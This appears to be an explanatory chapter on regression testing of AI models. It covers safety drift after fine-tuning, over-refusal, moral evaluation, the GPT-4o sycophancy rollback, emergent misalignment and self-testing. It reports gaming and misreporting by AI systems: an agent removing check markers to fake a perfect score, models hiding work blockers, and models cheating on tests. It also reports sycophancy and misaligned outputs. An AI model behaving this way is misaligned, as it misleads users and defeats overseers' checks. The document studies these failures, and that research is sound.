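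This may explain part of the conflict between the two studies. Fraser and colleagues saw no recovery, as compliance either kept rising with more training or stayed high. They used SORRY-Bench's judge, whereas the other study found the recovery in Llama Guard's labels. The studies also used different models and training settings, which may also have contributed.

The choice of test questions can also reverse a conclusion. After training on maths, Llama-8B gave fewer harmful replies than the original model to the SORRY-Bench questions, but more to 500 questions chosen because the person asking clearly meant harm. Llama Guard judged the replies to both sets.

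If a judge turns out to be faulty, the farm can rescore the saved replies, as it would after correcting a picture's label. It could also use two judges and have a person read the replies they disagree on. That saves time, but it misses any mistake that both judges make, so the person should read some of the other replies too.

### Refusing more can make a model less useful

Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data, a form of replay, is an obvious way to protect refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested two ways of using such examples in their three-task sequences.

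They mixed 500 stored examples into the 5,000 for each task. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless but suspicious-looking request with a helpful answer. The training objective was

loss = loss on the new task + β × loss on the stored answers + α × distance from the old scores

Setting β to 1 trains the model to give the stored answers. Setting α to 1 trains it to match the scores the original model gave each possible next word in those answers, a form of distillation. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested each setting alone, both together, and neither.

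The table gives averages over three of the six task orders. "Harmful" is the share of HarmBench requests that got a harmful reply. "Over-refusal" is the share of 500 difficult but harmless requests that the model refused.

| Training | Mistral: harmful | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: harmful | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| New tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
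| With stored answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With old scores | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Training on the stored answers nearly eliminated Mistral's harmful replies, but the model then refused two thirds of the difficult harmless requests. Training on the old scores mostly preserved what each model already did, including Mistral's tendency to help with harmful requests. Neither method is best for every model, because they differ in how much of the old behaviour they keep.

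The original Llama model refused almost three quarters of the difficult harmless requests. Ordinary fine-tuning made it far more willing to help with all requests, so it refused fewer harmless ones but also complied with more harmful ones. Whether that is a net loss depends on how much worse it is to help with a harmful request than to refuse a harmless one. A test made up only of harmful requests would not measure the improvement on harmless ones.

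The balance of the stored examples matters too. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Mistral with both methods on two of the task orders, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. Compared with the original mixture, over-refusal fell by 11 to 15 points, but harmful replies rose by 1 to 6 points.

Testing how well the models had learned their new tasks would not have revealed any of this. Mistral's average score for writing code stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 under all four kinds of training. If the farm checked only whether its assistant could fill in order forms, it could not tell an assistant that refuses 4% of awkward but harmless questions from one that refuses 66%.

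Measuring the model's internal signals could not replace the safety test either. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado averaged these signals for harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones. They compared the resulting direction with the same direction in the original model. A similarity of 1 means that the direction has not changed. For Mistral, the similarity was 0.737 after ordinary training and 0.718 after training with the stored answers, but the first version gave harmful replies to 69.6% of requests and the second to 1.0%. The version trained on the old scores had a similarity of 0.976 and gave harmful replies to 46.7%.

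These results come from automated judges, and nobody checked the judges' errors by hand. The requests were also fixed in advance, so the low rates may not hold against someone who keeps rewording a request until it works.

### Repairing a fine-tuned model

An engineer who finds that a model behaves less safely after fine-tuning can also try to repair it. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) describe SafeTune, a software library that measures such losses of safety and evaluates different repairs with the same tests. They fine-tuned four models of 3 to 8 billion weights on up to five kinds of harmless data each, giving 16 combinations of model and data, and averaged each version's refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests.

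The average fell in 15 of the 16 cases. Training on maths lowered it by at most 5.6 points, while training on general instructions lowered it by 26 to 44 points. Training on code lowered it by only 0.3 points in a Qwen model but by 64.5 points in a small Llama model, from 78.1% to 13.6%. The kind of training data did not reliably predict the size of the drop, so each fine-tuned model needed its own test.

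One repair for a finished model is arithmetic on its weights. The engineer takes a copy of the original model, gives it extra safety training, and works out how each weight changed. The repair adds those changes to the fine-tuned model:

repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + *a* × (weights after safety training − original weights)

The number *a* sets the strength of the repair. The calculation takes seconds once the extra safety training is done. A slower repair is to fine-tune the original model again with a method that protects its refusals. Another is to train the finished model against harmful replies. Seth and colleagues give these average refusal rates for four of the cases:

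| Model and new task | Original | Fine-tuned | Weight arithmetic | Protected fine-tuning | Training against harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Weight arithmetic did best after the mild loss, and the slower methods did better after the severe ones. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences between methods mean little. A refusal rate well above the original model's should prompt a check for over-refusal, since a model that refuses everything would score 100%. Seth and colleagues measure over-refusal separately for this reason and warn against treating a high average refusal rate as proof of safety.

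A repair is another adaptation, so it can also cause regressions. One method in the library reduced a model's score on maths problems to zero, which testing only its refusals would not have revealed.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found similarly surprising results with SafeLoRA, which compares a LoRA update with the changes that originally turned a raw model into a safe assistant. If the two differ too much, SafeLoRA moves the update closer to those changes. For Qwen-4B trained on maths, the most accurate version with SafeLoRA was more accurate than the one without it (79.1% against 72.8%) and gave fewer unsafe replies (6.9% against 8.5%). For Qwen-8B trained on science with reasoning, the most accurate version with SafeLoRA was less accurate (75.9% against 77.7%) and gave more unsafe replies (9.7% against 5.7%).

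### Why each test needs its own result

SafeTune's average combines seven test sets whose results can differ widely. After training on medical data, Llama-8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench. Anyone who used only HarmBench would have thought the model fairly safe, and the average would have hidden the difference.

A general test can also miss the harm that matters most in a particular job. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to assess credit risk. They tested it with ordinary harmful requests and with requests that invited it to discriminate against borrowers. They also counted how often it justified a decision by the borrower's sex, religion or another characteristic that lenders may not use.

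| Version | Refuses ordinary harmful requests | Gives biased reasons | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.5% | 66.7% | 0.341 |
| Fine-tuned | 87.5% | 95.8% | 0.524 |
| Repaired | 97.5% | 83.3% | 0.622 |

After fine-tuning, the model did slightly worse on the ordinary test and much worse on the lending test. The repair reversed all of the first loss but less than half of the second. A developer who looked only at the average of the two results could have approved a model that was more biased than the original.

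The percentages for biased reasons would all fit a test with only 24 requests, in which biased replies would have risen from 16 (66.7%) to 23 (95.8%). Even with so few requests, chance would produce a rise like that only about 1% or 2% of the time. But the original model refused 8.3% of the discriminatory requests and the fine-tuned one refused none, which could be a fall from two refusals to zero and is weak evidence of any change.

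An average can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared public fine-tuned models with the official versions they came from. One small Llama model fine-tuned for coding lost 3.1 points on tests of harmful requests, 2.1 on computer misuse, and 12.4 on knowledge and reasoning. It gained 12.6 points on tests of over-refusal because it refused fewer harmless requests. The average of the four scores fell by only 1.2 points.

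The farm could therefore set separate limits for harmful help, over-refusal, nonsense replies and mistakes in order forms, and accept a new version only if it stays within all of them. To limit false alarms, it could repeat a failed test with new requests before rejecting the update.

### A new version of a commercial model

Most of these studies used small models that anyone can download and fine-tune, but a company faces the same problem when it replaces a much larger model that is its main product. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and compared them with GPT-6 Astra from September. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models scored about the same as the old one on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work.

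In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. On the farm, if an assistant with this fault couldn't open the supplier's price list, it might fill in the order with guessed prices and report that the order was ready. A list of harmful requests could not reveal this fault, because asking for feed is harmless.

If eight of ten tests stayed level and two got worse by 10 points, the average would fall by only 2 points. Reporting tests separately shows readers which behaviour changed and engineers what to repair. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the new models, has a separate page called "Blocker Deception". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate entries for obeying restrictions, deceiving users about code and coping with a broken search tool.

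OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Those instructions are in Codex, not the model's weights, so a company that uses the same model in its own software would have to test whether the omissions return there.

Among the system card's other findings, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models had become worse at resisting *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested.

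Mowshowitz does not find the unchanged scores reassuring. He thought that GPT-6 Astra already behaved badly, so a new version that matches it may do so too. He also expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, while the models face harder challenges in use. On that view, an unchanged score means that safety is falling behind what is needed.

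## Can fixed cases detect a loss of moral behaviour?

Almost everyone agrees that the farm's assistant should refuse to explain how to poison a neighbour's dog, so a refusal test can treat that request much like a labelled picture. Most moral questions are harder to label than pictures. If a worker asks whether to tell the owner that a colleague has been taking eggs home, the answer may depend on how many eggs the colleague took, whether the owner lets staff have the cracked ones, and whether anyone has talked to the colleague about it. Thoughtful people who know all of this may still disagree.

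A *moral regression* is a change after which a component acts worse by the moral standard it should meet, whether or not its answers to the stored cases change. To detect one, the farm needs a test oracle for moral behaviour and has to decide which behaviour to test.

### Comparing a machine with an ethicist

The oracle could be a person trained in ethics. In an *Ethical Turing Test*, a machine and an ethicist resolve the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if its choices are similar enough to the ethicist's. The test adapts Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by whether people can tell its conversation from a person's. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea to a 2000 paper by Allen and colleagues and points out that the many objections to Turing's test also apply to the ethical version. One objection is that a machine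 might imitate good judgment without having any.

Disagreement among ethicists also weakens the method as a regression test. Suppose the farm stores one ethicist's answers to 200 dilemmas, and a second ethicist would agree with only 160 of them. An assistant that also agrees with 160 may be as good as the second ethicist. After an update, it could still agree with 160 even though ten appalling disagreements had replaced ten defensible ones.

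Other versions of the test rely on ordinary readers. For *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 US adults to rate moral evaluations by people and by the language model GPT-4 without knowing which was which, and also to tell the two apart. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 studies of moral competence in language models and found seven that used a test of this kind. In several of these, readers rated the models' answers as highly as people's or higher. But these ratings measure how good an answer seems to readers, so they are a poor way to detect a loss of moral behaviour in an assistant that has learned to please them.

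### Scoring actions by duties, consequences or example

Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues, in *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, name four problems for anyone who wants to test the ethics of a machine such as a self-driving car:

- Testers have to find revealing scenarios among a vast number of possible ones.
- There is no single ethical theory that everyone accepts.
- Even within one theory, it is hard to define an oracle that can judge conflicts between duties.
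- The people affected are diverse, and they need tests they can understand.

They propose a framework in which testers can choose between three kinds of oracle. The first scores actions by duties. Each action gets a value, and the vehicle passes if

value of the best available action − value of the chosen action ≤ ε

Here ε is a tolerance that the tester sets. In their example, failing to give way to an ambulance has a value of −1, damaging another car −0.5, and hitting a person −2. Suppose a vehicle blocks an ambulance in two situations, and the tolerance is 0.2:

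| Why the vehicle blocks the ambulance | Best available value | Chosen value | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving way would damage a parked car | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | Fail |
| Giving way would hit a pedestrian | −1 | −1 | 0 | Pass |

With a tolerance of 0.6, the vehicle would pass in both situations. In *Testing Ethical Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, a talk on the same project, Mousavi (2023) lists choosing the tolerance, setting the values and working out the best action as unsolved problems.

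An oracle based on consequences weighs and adds up the effects on everyone involved, so its verdict can change with the details. If the patient in the ambulance has a sprained ankle, a short delay may do less harm than wrecking a parked car, but the delay is far worse if the patient is having a heart attack. The duty oracle above would fail the vehicle in both cases because it does not take the patient's condition into account.

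The third oracle compares the vehicle with a moral exemplar, a record of what an ideal agent does in many situations. Akintunde and colleagues call this exemplar a "robotic saint". Everything the vehicle does has to be close to something the saint does, and vice versa. A variant checks whether the vehicle's behaviour gets closer to the saint's over longer stretches of driving. Engineers might build the exemplar from logs of good drivers and use accidents as examples of what to avoid. But if those drivers rarely met an ambulance, the record would contain little about how to respond to one.

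Whichever oracle the testers choose, they show a sample of the passes and failures to the people affected. Those people mark the results they disagree with, and a learning program adjusts the oracle until they have no more objections. The vehicle may still fail many tests, but the people now agree that those are failures. Different groups may end up with different oracles, which they can compare and discuss. This is an initial proposal and does not yet show that such oracles catch moral regressions.

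### The same verdict for different reasons

Testers usually ask a language model for a verdict, such as whether the worker should report the missing eggs. They can also examine the reasons it gives, or how it behaves when nobody has asked a moral question, for instance when it fills in an order or comments on a worker's plan.

Snoswell and colleagues found that 68 of the 69 studies tested verdicts and 66 used fixed cases. Only 33 asked for reasons and 27 judged their quality, and none checked whether the stated reasons had produced the verdict.

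Reasons matter because they affect what a model will do in cases outside the test. Suppose the old and new versions of the assistant both advise a farmer to tell a buyer that a horse is lame. The old version's answer depends on the buyer's interests, and the new version's on the risk that the buyer will sue. A stored case about an ordinary sale won't reveal the difference. But if the buyer is moving abroad and will never complain, the new version may advise the farmer to keep quiet.

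*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes how Haas and colleagues distinguish *moral performance*, which means producing acceptable answers, from *moral competence*, which means producing them for morally appropriate reasons. They call it the "facsimile problem" when a model imitates moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it.

Asking a model to explain itself is not enough to show whether it has lost moral behaviour. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 language models using a scale of moral development whose top stages appeal to general principles. The models nearly always used the language of those top stages, whatever their size and however the researchers phrased the question. Some models gave reasons that did not match the action they chose. The study suggests testing with pairs of dilemmas in which the most high-minded answer leads to the wrong action.

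The farm could write its own pairs of cases. In one pair, only a morally important detail changes, such as whether the buyer knows about the lameness, and the advice should change. In another, only an irrelevant detail changes, such as the colour of the horse, and the advice should stay the same. The second pair is a metamorphic relation like those for text classifiers, so it works even when people disagree about the right verdict. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites a study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

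### What a tidy case gives away

A stored dilemma usually contains little besides the facts that matter, often described in words like "steal" or "lie" that point to the problem. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps by giving six language models 12 short cases from earlier studies, then 12 new ones that buried the important facts among irrelevant details and avoided loaded words. In each experiment, nearly 600 people compared pairs of answers without being told whether a person or a model had written them.

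On the published cases, none of the six models did significantly worse than the human answers on any of five skills, and four did better at picking out the morally important facts. On the new cases, three did significantly worse than people at that skill. Readers would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list of facts to the human one an estimated 53% of the time on the published cases and 41% on the new ones. These gaps are modest, the models are now old, and the two sets of cases differed in other ways too. The researchers also picked the best human answer to each case, which made the comparison harder for the models.

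Zhu and Lazar are more optimistic. They re-examined MoReBench, a test in which philosophers wrote a scoring guide for each dilemma and a language model judges whether an answer covers each point. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 70.9% of the points when it wrote an ordinary answer. When Zhu and Lazar asked it to write a scoring guide instead, its guide covered 89.0%. They conclude that the models recognise many considerations that they leave out of an ordinary answer.

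That is good evidence that the models can identify what matters, but scoring guides might be a poor regression test. A small Llama model's guides covered 86.2% of the points, compared with 83.6% for the far more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. The small model's ordinary answers covered only 53.5%, compared with 71.9% for Gemini. An update could therefore make the assistant's advice much worse but hardly change its scoring guides.

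The philosophers' guides had faults as well. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% broke the benchmark's rule that scoring points should be general, and rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. A change to the scoring guide could therefore hide a decline in the assistant, as with the sorter's pictures.

*Position: Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* identifies another gap in current tests, which mostly compare a model's broad values with people's and rarely check whether it applies moral principles correctly to particular cases. An assistant could rate honesty as highly as ever in a questionnaire and still misjudge what honesty requires of someone selling a lame horse.

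### Two hundred unchanged verdicts

Suppose the farm stores 200 moral cases, each with a verdict that the owner and workers have agreed on. The farm then trains the assistant further on replies that workers rated highly. The new version gives the same 200 verdicts as the old one. By the earlier formula for clean results, the new version probably disagrees with the old one on less than 1.5% of similar cases.

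But workers had given their highest ratings to replies that praised them. A shepherd now writes that he has doubled the dose of worming medicine to save time, and that he is pleased with the idea. The new assistant praises his initiative, whereas the old one would have told him that the dose was dangerous. The new assistant also doesn't report files it can't open, because workers had given low ratings to messages about problems.

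None of the 200 cases covers this, since the shepherd did not ask a moral question. If someone asks the new assistant whether it is wrong to flatter a person into harming his animals, it still answers yes. The farm would need a separate test of conduct, made up of ordinary requests. The results might look like this:

| Test | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the agreed verdict on a moral case | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
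| Corrects a wrong dose when the worker asks neutrally | 48 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Corrects the same dose when the worker is proud of it | 46 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| Reports that it could not open a file | 49 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

The assistant still corrects wrong doses when the worker sounds neutral, so it has retained the right ones. But it has become less likely to contradict someone who wants praise.

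These tests of conduct are easier to score than many dilemmas. The right dose is printed on the packet, and the test harness removed the file, so the tester knows it was missing. It is harder to think of the test before the fault appears. The requests also have to look real, since an assistant that recognises a test may behave better than it does in ordinary use.

### An update that users liked

Something similar happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. An update made GPT-4o, the model behind it, noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

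The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

Before release, OpenAI ran its stored tests, including tests of behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran *A/B tests*, in which a small share of users got the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their instructions had not specifically mentioned sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers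 had discussed the risk and were studying related problems.

OpenAI had to choose between the good scores and the testers' impressions. It released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving, so OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

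An A/B test is a canary release, and a larger one might not have helped here. People tend to like flattery, so the fault could raise the ratings. Testing with ten times as many users would have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the update, but would not have shown whether it was good for them. The farm would face the same problem if it trained its assistant on workers' ratings and then used those ratings to judge it.

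OpenAI announced several changes to its release process:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to the checks before a release.
- Problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality could now block a release, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or testers' impressions.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers who wanted to give feedback.
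- The company would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The account comes from the company and includes no test scores, so outsiders can't tell how strongly the testers objected, or how often similar doubts about earlier updates had proved groundless. A gate that gave every tester a veto might block many good updates. Instead, a vague doubt could delay the update while someone turns it into a test. If a tester finds the assistant "slightly off", the farm could ask for the conversations behind that impression and run the same requests through the old and new versions.

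### Bad code and bad character

We can expect a model rewarded for pleasing people to flatter them. In other experiments, the misconduct had no obvious connection with the training. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it behave badly in conversations about other subjects. They called this *emergent misalignment*, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

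The training set contained 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that included a security flaw. According to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary of the study, the original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the trained version did so more than 80% of the time. The trained version also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a chosen set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. For example, the trained version suggested that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity.

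*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports two controls that help to show what caused this effect. The effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, so training on code alone did not cause it. It also did not appear when the training data presented the insecure code as educational, so the flaws in the code were not sufficient and the apparent purpose of the answers mattered.

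A test suite limited to programming would have missed the misconduct. If it checked only whether the programs ran, it might have missed the security flaws too. A security scan would have found the flaws, but not the model's answer about enslaving humanity. An engineer could reasonably have concluded that the model needed training in secure coding and was otherwise unchanged.

Testers can easily find the effect by asking questions unrelated to the narrow training. If a model misbehaves in 20% of its answers, the chance that 20 independent answers are all acceptable is 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or about 1%. The questions need to vary, because Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict how a model would do on each question from its internal signals before the narrow training,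 which might help testers choose what to ask.

### From car repairs to bank robbery

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They then trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each set and asked the copies 44 questions on other matters. Another model judged whether the answers showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts, and the researchers read a sample of the worst ones.

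Training on wrong answers, but not on correct ones, caused misalignment in every subject. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ideas, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so a loss of refusals can't fully explain the effect.

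Wang and colleagues looked for a cause inside the model with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that splits a network's internal signals into many separate features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. They propose that a model learns many kinds of character from its initial training text, and that further training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice and who also do other bad things.

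*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four models with public weights. Strengthening single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. But Nature Asia's English summary of the *Nature* paper says that how the behaviour spreads between tasks "remains unclear".

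The internal feature sometimes became more active before the test questions showed any misalignment. Wang and colleagues mixed wrong answers into correct ones in different proportions. Misalignment appeared on the 44 questions when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was wrong. The toxic-persona feature was already much more active when only 5% of the data was wrong and the misalignment score was still 0%. Another model, which had learned to cheat on programming tasks, also scored 0% on the questions but was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight in other tests. The feature was more active in that model too.

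Even a broad set of questions can miss unexpected kinds of misconduct, and checking internal features may help. Wang and colleagues caution that their case was easy because they already knew which behaviour to look for and the training had been short. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's measure of internal signals, by contrast, did not track how often their models gave harmful replies.

Bad training data does not always make a model misaligned. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on data that was half ordinary conversation and half risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement to take up extreme sports. Only one of the six became significantly misaligned, with a misalignment rate of 18%.

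The misconduct can also be easy to remove. Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code. A repaired model could therefore pass a test of general conduct and still be bad at the job it was trained for, so the farm needs to test both.

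### Preserving old mistakes

A regression test is meant to preserve the old version's good results, but on moral questions the old version may have been wrong. Suppose the farm copied its 200 verdicts from the first assistant's answers, and one says that castrating lambs without pain relief is acceptable because neighbouring farms do it. If a later version recommends pain relief, the check counts this as a negative flip and may reject the better assistant.

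When the labels come from the old version, that version scores 100% by definition, so the test can detect losses but not improvements. Even if people wrote the labels, the test preserves their beliefs at the time. Many societies once accepted practices that nearly everyone now condemns, and a machine required to match their moral judgments would have repeated their errors.

One reply is to hold some limits fixed and let the rest change after review. Charisi and colleagues suggest such a division for robots, in which decisions that could kill someone would follow a policy set in advance, while a robot could learn from its owner how to handle decisions about the owner's autonomy. For contested questions, Snoswell and colleagues recommend checking whether a verdict falls within a range that reasonable people could accept, instead of comparing it with a single right answer. They would also require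 adequate reasons and consistent treatment of similar cases.

The farm could sort its stored cases accordingly:

| Kind of case | Example | If the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Selling milk that contains antibiotics without telling the buyer | Reject a version that helps |
| Several reasonable answers | Reporting a colleague who takes eggs home | Accept if the new answer is also reasonable |
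| Standard under dispute | Castrating lambs without pain relief | Defer until people have reviewed both answers |

If 12 of the 200 answers change and four of those 12 concern disputed standards, people need to discuss only those four. They should see the old and new answers side by side without knowing which is which, so that they don't defend the old answer because it is familiar or automatically approve the new assistant's. If they decide the old answer was wrong, the farm can change the label.

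This arrangement still gives power to whoever sorts the cases. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts on how its AI models should behave, argues that turning contested moral views into a score or an ordered list also decides what form disagreement can take. The table has no row for the view of a worker who thinks the farm shouldn't keep lambs at all. The owner might also set a mistaken limit, such as a rule that the assistant must never advise workers to contact an animal-welfare inspector.

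The fixed limits therefore need review too, preferably at set times rather than just after an update has failed one. Akintunde and colleagues hope that people with little influence over a system's design could use their framework to test the system against their own concerns. On the farm, the workers could keep a set of cases separate from the owner's. If an update passed the owner's cases but failed one of the workers', the two sides could argue about the system's answer in that case.

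## Can a component be trusted with its own tests?

The workers' separate test cases are useful only if neither the owner nor the assistant can rewrite them unnoticed, so the value of a test result depends partly on who keeps the test. The farm could store its tests in the component, in a client such as the path planner, or with an organization that has no part in running the farm.

### What a component gains by testing itself

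A component can test itself quickly. The robot needs only minutes. If an outside laboratory took a week to test each version, a sorter that trained every night would be seven versions ahead by the time the results arrived.

Software inside the component can also read more than the final answer. The path planner receives only "dog", but the sorter's own software can read that "dog" beat "cat" by a margin of 2 last month and by 0.4 today, which is a warning even though no answer has changed. The toxic-persona feature that Wang and colleagues found inside GPT-4o was a similar early sign of misconduct.

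Self-tests also work when nobody else is around to check the component. A robot on a hill pasture with no phone signal can still reject a bad update overnight.

Each advantage has a drawback. Because the test is quick, a training program can run it hundreds of times a night and keep whichever version scores best, and the scores soon stop showing how well the component handles new cases. The internal readings come from the weights that have just changed, so a sorter that has learned to label dogs as cats may do so by a wide margin. Nobody is on the hill pasture to notice a false pass.

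The pictures, labels and scoring code also sit in the same memory as the sorter, where the program that trains it can change them. Training keeps any change that raises the score, and corrupting the test can raise it as easily as improving the sorter can. This can happen even though an image sorter has no motive to cheat.

### When the component learns the test

Suppose the robot saves every picture it sorts and trains on the collection each night, using labels wherever it has them. The built-in test runs its 400 pictures through the same software that handles the camera's pictures, so the robot saves those too. After a few weeks, the sorter correctly names 199 of the 200 stored dogs but only 150 of 200 dogs it has never seen. The stored pictures can't reveal this *leakage*, so the farm needs pictures that have never been on the robot.

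Language models learn from so much public text that a published test may already be in their training data. This was one concern for Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which describes a program that rewrites itself and keeps new versions according to their test scores. The program starts with a simple coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the program picks a version of the agent from an archive. That version reads the logs of its own test runs, then proposes and makes a change to its own code. The new version then attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it passes a small regression test, which checks that it still runs and can still edit code.

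Only the code around the language model changed, not the model's weights. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, which come from existing Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the starting version. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the figure rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The successful changes included replacing part of a file instead of the whole file, and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best.

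Zhang and colleagues think SWE-bench was probably in the model's training data. That can't easily explain the improvement, because the old and new versions used the same model. But the system might have found changes that suited only the tasks it was using, so the researchers tested the best version from each benchmark on the other. The version developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the version developed on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot version made only a small gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

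Some of the score was also luck, as often happens when a search reuses a small test set. The Polyglot winner scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to choose it, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting version scored about 14% on both, so the 50 tasks were not especially easy.

### When the component changes the test

Zhang and colleagues also tried their system on a fault in the language model. The model sometimes wrote a convincing record of running a program's tests, all of which passed, when it had run nothing. They scored each new version from 0 to 2 on how well it prevented these fabrications. The check relied on special markers that the agent's code recorded whenever it actually used a tool.

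One version scored 1.67 by legitimate means, such as deleting invented results from the model's output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, but it had not solved the problem. It had removed the markers the check relied on, against its instructions, so the check found nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues call this *objective hacking*. A gate that kept the highest-scoring version would have selected this one over the legitimate one.

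The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agent during the rewriting, and they report that such gaming was more common when the code was visible. Hiding it helped but was not enough, because the check still depended on records the agent could change. They suggest exploring a part of the system that the agent can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

That separation matters more as systems become able to change more of themselves. Zhang and colleagues kept the rules for choosing versions from the archive fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, such as Hyperagents, whose procedure for making changes can also be changed. If a system could also change the rules for accepting a change, it could loosen them.

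Ordinary harness faults can raise or lower a score, but selection for high scores keeps the ones that raise it. For example, the farm's training program might also be allowed to adjust the code that prepares pictures, including a filter that discards unreadable ones. The sorter gets 380 of 400 pictures right. A stricter filter then discards 20 pictures, 15 of which the sorter had got wrong. The score rises from 95% to 98.7% (375 of 380) with no change to the sorter's weights, so the program keeps the filter. A simple defence is to fix the number of pictures in advance and count each missing one as an error.

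Language models that carry out long tasks often try to get round tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that every model it measured tried to cheat some of the time in its cybersecurity tests. More capable models showed no clear tendency to cheat more or less. AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains the model. The farm therefore can't assume that a new assistant will leave the tests alone just because it is capable.

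### When the component recognises the test

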